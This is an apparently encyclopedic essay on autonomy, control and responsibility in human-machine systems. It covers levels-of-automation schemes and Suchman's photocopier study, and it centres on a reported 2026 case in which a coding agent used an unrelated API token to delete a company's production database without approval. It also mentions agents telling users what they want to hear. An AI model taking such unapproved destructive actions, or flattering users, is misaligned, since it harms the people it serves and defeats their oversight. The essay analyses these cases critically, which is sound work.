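# Autonomy in human-machine systems: who acts, who controls and who answers for the result

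## What autonomy, agency and responsibility mean when people and machines act together

A human-machine system is any arrangement in which people and machines produce an outcome together, such as a pilot with an autopilot, a radiologist with software that flags tumours, or a programmer with a tool that edits files and runs commands. Autonomy, in the loosest sense, is the capacity to act without someone else directing each step. Since the 1980s, engineers, psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have disagreed about which part of such a system has that capacity, and whether it belongs to any single part at all. The disagreement matters most after something has gone wrong, when people want to know who did it, who could have stopped it and who should answer for it. The answer may not be the same for all three questions.

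An accident at a small software company in April 2026 raises all of these questions. It caused a bad weekend but no deaths, and the people involved wrote about it at length, so it is a good case to study.

### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, it was using Anysphere's coding tool Cursor to run Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor and the model together formed an AI agent, a system that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through software tools towards a goal. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day.

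The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software where developers try out changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential that did not match. Nobody had told it what to do if that happened. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to an outside service to prove it has permission. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, its cloud provider. The agent sent the token to Railway's programming interface (the API) with a request to delete a storage volume. Railway's servers accepted the token and deleted the volume without requesting confirmation. The whole thing took nine seconds, by Crane's account, and the volume held the production database, the live one that customers depended on. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from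 rental firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The three months of data that Crane feared had gone for good were recoverable. When he wrote his post, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Railway's developer relations engineer, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps "disaster backups" off site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the interface. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the data thirty minutes after connecting with Crane, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News report that mistakes Cursor for a Railway product.

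Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively gives full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, limited to a single workspace or project, and concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Narrower tokens did exist, but Abdelwahab lists none that PocketOS could have limited to domain changes. The closest option, a system of granular permissions, was for third-party apps.

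Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* that the agent was reportedly under instruction not to touch production, but Crane's post contains no such instruction. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced a text quoting a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and a call to Railway's API is not a git command, so the deletion went against the rule's purpose more clearly than its wording. The text also opens with an emphatic line against guessing, which is apparently another rule. By its own account, the agent had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging.

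Railway changed its API within days so that deletions take effect after 48 hours and customers can undo them. Its dashboard, the web page where people manage their systems, already worked that way. At first, neither of the other two companies, Cursor and Anthropic, seemed to have addressed its part in the matter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

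### Who contributed

At least five parties besides the agent contributed to the deletion. Crane's post does not name the person who gave the agent its task, but it may have been Crane.

| Party | Helped cause it? | Did it? | Could have prevented it? | Should answer for it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, model developer | Yes: its model generated the request | Only if a developer does whatever its model does | Perhaps, by training the model to stop and ask | Open; Crane set the question aside for later |
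| Anysphere, tool maker | Yes: Cursor let the model run commands | Only if a tool maker does whatever its tool does | Probably, by blocking destructive commands until a person approves | Crane says yes, since Cursor advertised such guardrails |
| Railway, cloud provider | Yes: its API deleted the volume at once | Its servers erased the data, on someone else's request | Yes, with the delay its dashboard already had | In part; it fixed the API but also blamed a "rogue customer AI" |
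| PocketOS, the company | Yes: it left the token within reach | Only if a company does whatever its tools do | Yes, by storing the token elsewhere | To its customers, yes |
| The user who set the task | Yes: no task, no deletion | No: the user asked for something else | Only by checking each command before it ran | Depends on what the user could have expected |
| The agent | Yes | Yes, in everyday speech | It could have stopped; whether that counts as a choice is in dispute | In dispute |

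Everyone in the table helped cause the deletion, so identifying a cause does little to establish who is responsible. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records of AI agent failures and demonstrated exploits, treats this as normal, attributing harm to a model's behaviour combined with credentials, access to tools and the authority that people have delegated. Recording only one main cause hides this combination. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* names Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers and PocketOS and Crane as deployers, but an automatic classifier lists the main cause as "AI". Railway appears only through its API, which the entry wrongly counts among the AI systems involved.

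### Five terms that come apart

*Agency* is the capacity to act, a deliberately minimal definition. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman starts from agency as "the capacity for action" and leaves open what that capacity involves because she wants to find out. If agency requires only producing changes in the world in pursuit of a goal, the Cursor agent had it. If it requires intentions, or an understanding of what a database is for, it is less clear whether the Cursor agent had it.

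*Attribution* means saying whose action something was. It differs from naming a cause. Whoever saved the token to a file helped cause the deletion, but nobody would say that this person deleted the database. Attribution also differs from blame, because someone can do a thing without being to blame for it. In the PocketOS case, attribution is harder than it looks because "The agent did it" and "PocketOS deleted its own database" are both natural things to say.

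*Responsibility* here means being a fit target of praise or blame for an action or outcome. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reproduces a reply to a critic in which Crane accepted some blame: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." He also asked whether a driver who paid for airbags is at fault when the car turns out to have none. The comparison works against vendors who sold protection they did not supply, but it does less to excuse having the key on the computer. A driver can be careless and the airbags missing in the same crash, and blame for one does not reduce blame for the other.

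*Accountability* is an obligation to explain and justify an outcome to someone entitled to ask. PocketOS owed its customers an explanation on Saturday morning whether or not it was to blame. A good explanation needs records. Leung and colleagues distinguish reconstructing what happened from reconstructing the AI system's state at the time, meaning which instructions were active, which credentials it could reach and which approvals took place. Crane published the command and the agent's later text, but no log of the steps between the credential error and the deletion, so his claim that the agent "went looking" for a token rests on his word.

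*Liability* is the legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment. It may not require fault. Under many product-liability laws, a manufacturer must pay for damage from a defective product however careful it was. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. American law has not settled how to treat such cases. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, said in September 2026 that he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", by which he meant treating AI agents as independent actors. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan interprets consumer-protection liability as covering what a company's autonomous agents do. The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) is more cautious in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, pointing out that no rule, statute or court ruling yet supports the chairman's remarks.

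### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that people are responsible for what happened only if they had control over it and knew, or were in a position to know, what they were doing. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who held that force and ignorance can each make an act involuntary.

A person controls an outcome only if it depends on what they do and they have a workable means of changing it and the time to use it. A written rule may provide none of this. Leung and colleagues argue that an instruction in a prompt is not a boundary if the system still has the tools and credentials to carry out the forbidden action. For them, a boundary is something like an access policy that refuses deletion requests, or an approval step that needs a second party. In Brinsa's account of the PocketOS case, the rules forbade the action but the token allowed it.

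During the nine seconds, then, nobody at PocketOS had control of the deletion. Someone may still be responsible because of a choice they made earlier, when they did have control. A drunk driver who can no longer steer is still responsible for the crash because they chose to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing. One can likewise trace the deletion to the day PocketOS saved the token, or the day Railway left immediate deletion in its API. But tracing works only if the person could have foreseen at the time roughly where the choice might lead, so it depends on the knowledge condition.

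Knowledge in this sense requires understanding what one is doing and what kind of harm could follow, but not foreseeing exactly what will happen. Ignorance excuses only those who could not reasonably have been expected to know better. A similar idea appears in law. According to Brinsa, Ferguson argued in a 2024 dissent that the provider of a product with lawful uses becomes liable for a customer's lawbreaking only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law.

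In April 2026, PocketOS knew where the token was but did not know that it could delete volumes. Railway knew what its tokens could do and that agents were using its platform, but presumably not that an agent could reach this one. Anysphere and Anthropic probably did not know about the token, but they had reason to know that coding agents sometimes destroy data. *The Agent Incident Registry* includes a July 2025 case in which an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, and Crane lists earlier complaints about Cursor. Together the parties knew enough to foresee the accident, but quite possibly none of them knew enough alone. Whether that excuses all of them or none of them is one of the harder questions in the field.

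### Two distinctions about autonomy

After the agent sent its request, no human was involved and no machine did any planning. Railway's API is an *automatic* system, which responds to a given input with an operation that its engineers fixed in advance. It received a valid token and a delete request and carried out the deletion, as it would have for a routine deployment script. The Cursor agent was *autonomous* in the engineering sense because someone gave it a goal and it arrived at a step that no person had specified.

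The difference lies in who chose the step, and the model's computations may be as mechanical as the API's. The line isn't sharp, and a satnav that recalculates a route falls somewhere near it. For some purposes the difference doesn't matter. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the release note for the 48-hour delay, describes the delay as protection against "a runaway script or an overeager agent".

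The second distinction, between machine autonomy and moral autonomy, causes more trouble. *Machine autonomy* is the engineering sense just described: a system pursues a goal without step-by-step human direction. *Moral autonomy*, a notion that owes most to Kant, is governing oneself by reasons or principles one can recognise as one's own. A morally autonomous being can ask whether a goal is worth pursuing and refuse it if it is not. Either kind of autonomy can exist without the other. A nurse who follows a strict protocol has little freedom over the steps but keeps her moral autonomy, which is why we would blame her for carrying out an order she could see was monstrous. A robot vacuum cleaner finds its own way round a flat but cannot judge whether cleaning it is worthwhile.

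Here is what happens when an argument slides from one sense to the other:

1. The agent deleted the database autonomously.
2. Whoever acts autonomously is responsible for what they do.
3. So the agent is responsible for the deletion.

The first line is true if "autonomy" means machine autonomy, because no person chose the step. The second is plausible only if it means moral autonomy. No single meaning makes both lines true on the evidence given, so the conclusion does not follow. It could still be true, but someone would have to show separately that the agent governs itself by reasons of its own. Press reports make the two meanings easy to confuse. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) describes the system as "independently" choosing to wipe the data, which is fair as a description of machine autonomy but also suggests moral autonomy.

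The agent later wrote, "I violated every principle I was given," which Crane called a confession. The text is weak evidence about what produced the deletion, and weaker evidence still that the agent held the principles as its own. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* warns that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and in the conversation, and that studies have found agents telling users what they want to hear. The agent also wrote the text after the deletion, in reply to a request from the man whose data it had deleted.

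People also make the opposite mistake. They reason that because a machine has no moral autonomy, it merely does as it is told, and so whoever gave the instructions performed the act. Ferguson came close to this when he said, in Brinsa's report, that audit trails had shown supposedly runaway systems following their instructions. The PocketOS agent had no instruction to delete anything, yet it did so while staying within the access that people had given it. A theory of who acts in such systems has to account for this.

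### The rival positions

One tradition, mainly in engineering, treats autonomy as a quantity that designers divide between person and machine. Suchman and the sociologist Jutta Weber treat it as an effect of a particular arrangement of people, machines and institutions that makes certain actions possible. Suchman calls such an arrangement a configuration.

Some philosophers hold that machines can create a responsibility gap, where a harm calls for someone to be responsible but no one can fairly be blamed. Their opponents reply that people, organisations or perhaps machines themselves can answer for what happened. Advocates of meaningful human control want designers and users to ensure beforehand that someone has real, informed control over the system.

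## Autonomy as a quantity divided between person and machine

A company that automates part of a job must decide beforehand which steps the machine will take by itself, which it will only propose and which a person will do. If the company writes this down, supervisors know what to watch, and after an accident an investigator can compare what happened with what should have happened. Hospitals divide tasks in much the same way for junior doctors, who may prescribe some drugs alone but need a senior colleague's signature for others. If a prescription harms a patient, it matters whether it needed a signature and who signed it.

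A machine can have more or less autonomy for a given task, and a person does whatever the machine does not. Treating autonomy as a quantity in this way is useful in practice because designers can specify the split, test whether the system keeps to it, and change it for one task without changing the others. If they do this well, the split shows who controlled what, and responsibility can be assigned on that basis.

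### Supervisory control and the ten levels

Much of this thinking began with underwater robots. In the 1970s, commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at a high rate, and engineers wanted to replace them with machines. Nobody could yet build a robot that worked alone at depth, and steering a mechanical arm by hand using murky video was slow and clumsy. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed ways for a person and a computer to share the work. They favoured supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a machine carries out the task.

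In SUPERMAN, for example, a system that T. L. Brooks was developing at MIT at the time, the operator starts the task of taking a nut off a bolt by guiding the arm to the nut once and recording the position. The operator then enters a short program that tells the arm to grip the nut, turn it half a turn and pull. If the arm meets more than a set amount of resistance, the nut is still on the bolt, so the arm lets go, returns and turns again. If it meets less, the nut is free and the operator gets control back. The operator can also take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. The computer uses the force readings to determine how many turns the nut needs, within limits that the operator chose.

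Sheridan and Verplank ranked the possible divisions of work on a scale of ten levels, which in paraphrase runs as follows:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also recommends an option, which the person can ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
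5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and gives the person enough warning to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and determines whether to report.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report.

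The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for blame. At level 5 the machine acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. A person who lets a bad action pass at level 6 has only failed to stop it, and may not have been looking, whereas at level 5 they would have had to approve it. From level 7 upwards the person cannot stop a particular action in advance, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. This affects accountability because at level 9 the person who has to explain an outcome may not know it occurred.

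### A level for each stage of the task

A single number describes most jobs only crudely. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, therefore split a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. An air traffic control centre might have high levels in the first two stages, with fully automated radar tracking and software that predicts which aircraft will come too close, but a low level in the third, where the controller still chooses the instruction.

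The model is meant as a design tool. For each stage, designers ask how a given level of automation would affect the people involved, including their workload, their grasp of the situation and their skills. They then ask how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. Automating the gathering and analysis of information often meets these criteria. Automating decisions calls for more caution when errors would be serious, because a person who receives a finished decision may no longer be equipped to question it.

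### The fallback role in driving automation

SAE International, an engineering society, applied the idea to cars in its J3016 standard, first published in 2014. J3016 has six levels, and the important question at each is who must act as the fallback when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

At Levels 0 to 2 of driving automation, the driver must watch the road throughout, even when a Level 2 feature is steering, accelerating and braking. A Level 3 feature does all the driving under stated conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the person may stop watching but must be ready to take over when the car signals. A Level 4 system also works only under stated conditions, but it provides its own fallback, for example by pulling over and stopping. A Level 5 system does the same without being limited to those conditions.

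A car may move in exactly the same way at Level 2 and Level 3. The levels differ in whether the driver should be watching, which is often what people most want to know after a crash. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of AI agents, cites the driving levels as an example of how a scale can anchor regulation and industry practice.

But people can have a role under a standard without knowing it. *Towards a Human Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, a white paper from MIT's AgeLab, reports that consumers are often confused about what their cars can do, and proposes telling them only whether they are "driving" or "riding". A driver who mistakes a Level 2 feature for a Level 3 one is still the fallback without realizing it. Whether this excuses the driver depends partly on what the carmaker led them to believe.

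### Levels for AI agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | Who leads the work | What the user can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user; the agent helps on request | Direct everything |
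| 2 | Collaborator | Both, often in parallel | Edit the plan and take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, which seeks the user's views | Pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Approve or refuse certain actions; supply missing credentials |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the logs; switch the agent off |

One example follows the same agent, with the same model, tools and request, through all five levels to show that autonomy differs from capability. The request is for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At Level 2, the agent hits a paywall and tells the user, who decides whether the article is worth getting. At Level 4, it asks for a password or access key and changes its analysis if the user has none. At Level 5, if it meets an obstacle, it keeps trying solutions until one works or changes its approach to avoid the obstacle.

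Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level of autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, the agent is rated Level 5. If not, a standby user offers the kind of help that goes with Level 4, then Level 3, and so on until the agent succeeds. This works for an agent that stops and waits for answers, but poorly for one that never asks, because an agent that carries on and fails would be rated lower even though it involved its user no more than before. The score would then partly reflect skill, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

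*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a successor from ExxonMobil, makes the separation more explicit. Zheng and colleagues object that Feng's levels provide no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or what harm could follow. They use two scales. One rates the agent's capability from C1 to C5, and the other rates the autonomy the organisation allows it from A1 to A5. Capability sets an upper limit on autonomy, and the organisation chooses a level within that limit by asking how serious the effects could be, whether anyone can reverse them and who will answer for them.

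Each permitted level also has a different typical failure. At A2 the agent only advises, so the danger is that it makes human decisions worse. At A3 it acts, but its actions must be approved, reversible or otherwise safeguarded against harm. At A4 people set goals and limits without supervising the steps, so failures tend to come from bad design. At A5 people set only policies, and the organisation that delegated the authority is accountable. Zheng and colleagues' rule is that an organisation should never allow an agent more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to answer for. Of the scales here, theirs goes furthest towards linking autonomy to accountability, though it depends on organisations choosing to accept that responsibility.

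What "Level 3" says about an agent's autonomy depends on the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the consultant at Level 2. In Feng's scheme, the user is the consultant, at Level 3. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that send emails and run commands, uses a scale by Mirsky on which an agent reaches Level 3 only if it recognises when a situation is beyond its competence and hands over to a person. Never handing over therefore keeps an agent below Level 3 on Mirsky's scale but moves it towards the top of Feng's.

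### Scoring the PocketOS agent

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database is a good test, because the two main schemes rate it differently. Here is the deletion on the four-stage scheme:

| Stage | What happened | Automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring information | The agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task | High |
| Analysing it | The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | High |
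| Deciding | The agent chose to delete the volume; nobody approved or had warning | High: at least 7 on the ten-level scale |
| Acting | The agent sent the request and Railway's servers carried it out at once | High, but split between two companies' machines |

The exact score for the decision depends on what counts as the job. If the job is the routine work in staging that the user had asked for, a person decided that it should be done, and the score is from 7 to 9. If the job is the deletion, the agent alone decided that it should be done, which puts the score at 10.

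The PocketOS agent probably fits Level 4 of the user-role scheme best. It later quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requests them, which makes the user an approver. A Level 4 agent whose credential does not work asks the user for a working one. The PocketOS agent instead went around the obstacle, which is how Feng and colleagues describe Level 5. But a Level 5 user is an observer who can only read logs and press an off-switch, whereas Crane could still give the agent instructions and got a reply when he asked it to explain itself.

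The four-stage profile describes the nine seconds themselves, in which the machine did everything. The user-role level describes how the developers meant the agent and its user to work together, with a role for the user that the agent never called on them to play. Both descriptions are accurate. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by design, so by their definition the agent is still Level 4, though it misbehaved. Someone who defined autonomy by conduct would call it Level 5, and would be more inclined to ask why PocketOS was running a Level 5 agent near its production data.

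Neither scheme accounts for how the token changed what the agent could do. Feng and colleagues suggest that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent will operate, and a certificate would hold only for a given set of tools and environment. Finding the token in effect gave the agent a new tool in the middle of the job, so a certificate would have lapsed without anyone knowing. Zheng and colleagues' permitted levels have a similar weakness. At A3, an irreversible deletion without approval or other protection would have been prohibited, but the token would still have worked.

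### The case against levels

The best-known criticism of levels of autonomy is in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The report recommended that the armed forces stop using levels of autonomy to guide design, although it also found that they were making too little use of autonomous systems.

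One of the Board's main complaints was that a system can be at several levels at once. A drone may hold its course on its own while a person chooses its targets, and this division of work may change between take-off and landing. The four-stage model answers part of this objection, but it still needs a new profile for every function and phase. The Board's other main complaint was that levels had focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. Designers who used the scale as a guide had aimed for higher levels, and had built machines that performed particular functions well but coped badly with surprises.

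Instead of levels, the Board proposed examining each design from three angles: the different people in the chain of command, the phases of the mission, and trade-offs such as efficiency against thoroughness. It warned that when designers make these trade-offs without noticing, the results include failures that people then blame on "human error". The Board's framework still requires an explicit allocation of functions and responsibilities between human and computer, as Sheridan and Verplank's successors also wanted.

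Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, went further and denied that autonomy is one thing. They separate self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. Early Mars rovers could do more without help than NASA allowed, because a mistake would have had such serious consequences, and a large team of engineers directed them closely. The opposite error is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, which Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust. The PocketOS agent fits this description well, since it was free to delete a volume but could not tell what the volume held.

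They also dispute the assumption that a machine can take over a piece of human work without changing the rest. A person who uses a household robot is still involved in the chore, because they now have to set the robot's goals and monitor it. If that is right, the person's share does not simply shrink as the machine's grows, though the engineering view requires it to. Taking a step away from a person can create work that was in nobody's job description, and an accident may happen during that work.

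*Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal paper, raises a different objection to the EU's AI Act and other frameworks that refer to "levels of autonomy". It argues that the move to AI agents is a change in how systems are built, which no sliding scale can capture. This argument counts against a single scale running from a thermostat to a coding agent. It is weaker against Feng and colleagues, whose example keeps the model and tools fixed and varies only how far the agent involves its user.

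### What the defenders kept

The argument peaked in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, who had helped develop levels of automation, opened the issue by reviewing the criticisms of them. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists several, including the complaint that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes".

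*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) argues that a useful level of automation would include an account of how it affects people's performance, workload and awareness, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong. Kaber reworked the levels of driving automation as an example, and his version of Level 3 gives the person more to do, especially in monitoring the road and the system. Such an account would also help in deciding who is responsible, because it matters whether people can in practice do what a level requires of them.

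In Kaber's summary, Mica Endsley, a specialist in how operators keep track of what is happening, also defended levels as useful but held that designers need to look beyond them. Her model in *From Here to Autonomy* combines levels with factors such as trust, monitoring and the operator's awareness of the situation. On this view, someone still has to choose a level, but that choice alone does not determine how well a person will be able to oversee the machine.

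Jamieson and Skraaning, in the same issue, were less hopeful. They agreed with much of Kaber's criticism of the evidence, including the gap between what the models predict and what operators of complex systems do, and thought the whole approach was nearing a crisis. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the model and elaborating it could both address some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan himself doubted that dividing functions between people and machines could ever become a science. He expected the design of large systems to keep depending mostly on "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

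The defenders conceded a good deal. None of them needs to claim that a whole system sits at one level, or that a higher level is better. Later schemes have also adopted Bradshaw's main distinction, since Zheng and colleagues' capability and permission closely resemble self-sufficiency and self-directedness. The defenders can still make the more modest claim that, for a particular function at a particular time, we can specify how much a machine does before a person has a say.

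### What a level tells an investigator

An assigned level still shows whose decision should have come before the action, and whether a person's job was to approve it, veto it or only watch. If the PocketOS user had approved the deletion, it would be natural to say that the user deleted the database through the agent. Since nobody approved it, the deletion was the agent's action, and the human contributions came earlier.

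However, an assigned level is only evidence of what someone intended. An investigator still needs logs to learn what happened, and these should show how long people had to respond when asked for approval. The investigator also needs to know who chose the level and whether they had the authority to do so. Naikar, another contributor to the 2018 issue, pointed out that a level describes who does what but not who *can* do what, which was the important question at PocketOS.

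Most of these scales also include only two parties, a person and a machine, while at least five parties besides the agent contributed to the deletion. This is a problem because another company can change the level of autonomy, as Railway did by adding a 48-hour delay on deletions to its software. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the delay moves the same deletion from level 7 or above to something like level 6, where a person has time to say no. The agent's model, its instructions and its user's role could all stay the same.

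## Suchman's photocopier study and the difference between plans and action

An assigned level of automation is a kind of plan, since it sets out in advance who will do what. At PocketOS the plan gave the user a say over destructive commands, and the agent deleted the volume without asking. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) gives reasons to think that following a plan is never as simple as it sounds, which complicates the natural description of the deletion as a failure to follow the plan. Suchman's evidence came from people trying to photocopy a document. She wrote the report as her doctoral thesis at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where colleagues had built a computer system to coach people through using a large copier.

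### Action as carrying out a plan

Her colleagues had borrowed a theory of action from the AI research of the time. According to this theory, a person has a goal, works out a sequence of steps that leads to it, and acts by carrying out those steps. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before the person can take it, and effects, which may satisfy the preconditions of the next step. In 1960 the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had written that a plan is essentially the same for an organism as a program is for a computer.

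The theory had some success in robotics. Shakey, a robot that Stanford Research Institute began developing in the mid-1960s, moved objects between rooms using a planning program called STRIPS. The program worked backward from the goal, searching for an action that would achieve it, then for actions that would satisfy that action's preconditions, and so on until it reached the present state. A second program, PLANEX, tracked progress, mostly by assuming that Shakey had done what the plan specified. It used a camera to check the robot's position only when the estimated accumulated error grew large enough.

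According to the same theory, if action means carrying out a plan, then understanding someone means working out which plan they are carrying out. This can be hard because the same plan can lead to very different behaviour. The AI researcher James Allen pointed out that turning on a light usually involves flipping a switch, but in an old house it might involve hitting the wall.

Suchman thought this account described the problem without solving it. She took an example from the linguist John Gumperz, in which a secretary asks a colleague, "Are you going to be here for ten minutes?" The colleague tells her to go ahead and take her break. The colleague has clearly recognised a plan, but how she did so still needs explaining. We could write a rule that treats such questions as requests for a break when they are asked around break time, but it would cover few situations and would not reliably predict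 the reply even in those. The colleague understood the question because of what was going on in that office at that moment, and she had no list of rules for working out which parts of it mattered.

### The copier and its help system

Xerox had advertised the copier with a figure in a white lab coat and assured users that they only had to press the green button. Customers complained that it was too complicated. As Suchman recalled in 2007, customer service managers travelled to PARC to ask for help, and her colleagues responded by designing an "intelligent, interactive" interface. Its designer, Richard Fikes, had co-written the paper that introduced STRIPS.

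The help system first asked the user about the job, such as whether the document was bound, how many copies they wanted and whether to print on both sides. It used the answers to select a plan, which it presented as a series of screens with instructions and drawings. The last instruction on each screen called for an action the copier could detect, such as closing a cover. When the copier detected this action, the system showed the next screen.

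To choose a screen, the program worked backwards from the final step, much as STRIPS did. If that step was not complete, the program checked which of its requirements were missing, and each missing requirement pointed to an earlier step. If a user repeated a job with the document already in place and the cover closed, the program skipped the instructions for those steps and went straight to the Start button. It relied only on the closed cover, since it had no record that the user had done the job before and could not detect whether there was a document on the glass.

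The program inferred what users were doing from a few changes in the copier's state. It assumed they were following the instructions and therefore the plan behind them.

### Filming what the machine could not detect

Suchman had earlier spent about twenty hours watching people in offices use the same model of copier with written instructions instead of the help system. She saw that they were confused, but with only pencil and paper she was as confused as they were. She used video for the new study. She chose tasks that had caused trouble in real offices, gave them to people who had never used the system, and left them alone with it. The participants included eminent computer scientists, so a general lack of technical skill does not explain the results.

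Some participants worked in pairs, which Suchman encouraged. Two people sharing a simple job have to tell each other what they think is happening and what to do next, so she got a running commentary without an experimenter having to ask for one.

Suchman transcribed the tapes in four columns. The first recorded what users said and did that the machine could not detect, and the second recorded the few actions it could detect. The third showed what the machine displayed or did in response. The fourth gave the design rationale, meaning what the designer had assumed was going on. The two middle columns contained everything that passed between user and machine. By reading across a row, she could compare what the users thought they were doing with what the program treated them as doing.

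### Four copies of page one

In one session, two users wanted four copies of an unbound document with several pages. The copier had an automatic feeder that took the whole stack at once. This is what happened, in paraphrase, using Suchman's columns:

| Users: not detectable | Users: detectable | Machine: display or action | Design rationale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| | | Instruction to put all the originals in the feeder | The user needs to load the document |
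| They load only the first page | Something is in the feeder | Instruction to press Start | The document is loaded |
| One user hunts for the button; her partner points to it on the screen | Start selected | Prints four copies; instruction to remove the originals | The job is complete apart from clearing up |
| "So it made four of the first?" She looks at the screen and says okay | | No change | |
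| She takes out page one to make room for page two | The feeder is empty | Instruction to remove the copies | The originals are gone |
| She asks whether the screen says to put page two in yet, then puts it in | Something is in the feeder | Instruction to remove the originals | The originals are still there |
| She says she has moved the original and put in the second | | No change | The user still has to empty the feeder |

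The mistake comes in the second row. Older copiers took one page at a time, and the users probably assumed that this one did too. The instruction asked for all the originals, but nothing on the tape indicates that they read it. The program could detect that the feeder held something but not that it was one page of several, so it moved on to the next screen. The users took this as confirmation that they had loaded the document correctly.

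In the fourth row they had a good chance to catch the mistake. Anyone who knew the copier and heard "So it made four of the first?" would have realised that there were more pages and explained the feeder. But the machine could not hear the question. The user looked to the screen for an answer and found a notice that the copies had been made. The notice was true whether she meant four copies of the document or four copies of its first page.

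By the last row the misunderstanding had become hard to undo. The instruction to remove the originals now required her to remove the page she had just inserted. She thought it described what she had already done, and waited for the machine to copy page two. The program would not continue until the feeder was empty. Suchman called this kind of trouble a garden path, because a wrong action fits the requirements well enough to pass, and its source is hard to find by the time anything looks odd.

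A better design might have caught this problem. The opening questions asked roughly how many images there were to copy, so the program might have compared the answer with the number of sheets in the feeder. Suchman granted that one could easily imagine a test for this case, but she argued that a human observer needed no such test because the user's own words revealed the problem. A designer has to anticipate each misunderstanding and find a detectable sign of it, while a person standing nearby can notice one that nobody anticipated.

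### What each side had to go on

Users interpreted the copier's behavior as they would a person's in conversation. They took a new instruction to mean that they had done the last step correctly, a long silence to mean that they had not finished it, and a repeated instruction to mean that they should do it again or do it better. These assumptions are sensible with a human instructor, and they often worked with the copier too.

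Users failed when the machine did something that a human instructor would not. Several pairs mistook a large hinged part of the copier for the document cover and closed it. This returned the machine to an earlier state, so the program displayed the earlier instruction again. One pair took the changed screen for progress. The instruction mentioned sliding a cover firmly to the left, and one of them remarked that she hadn't slid anything, "I just banged it down," but they carried on.

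Users could also mistake correct actions for errors. To make five copies of a bound document, they first had to produce a single loose copy for the feeder. Two users saw one sheet come out, concluded that something had gone wrong and asked each other what to do. The program didn't offer a remedy because it had detected no problem.

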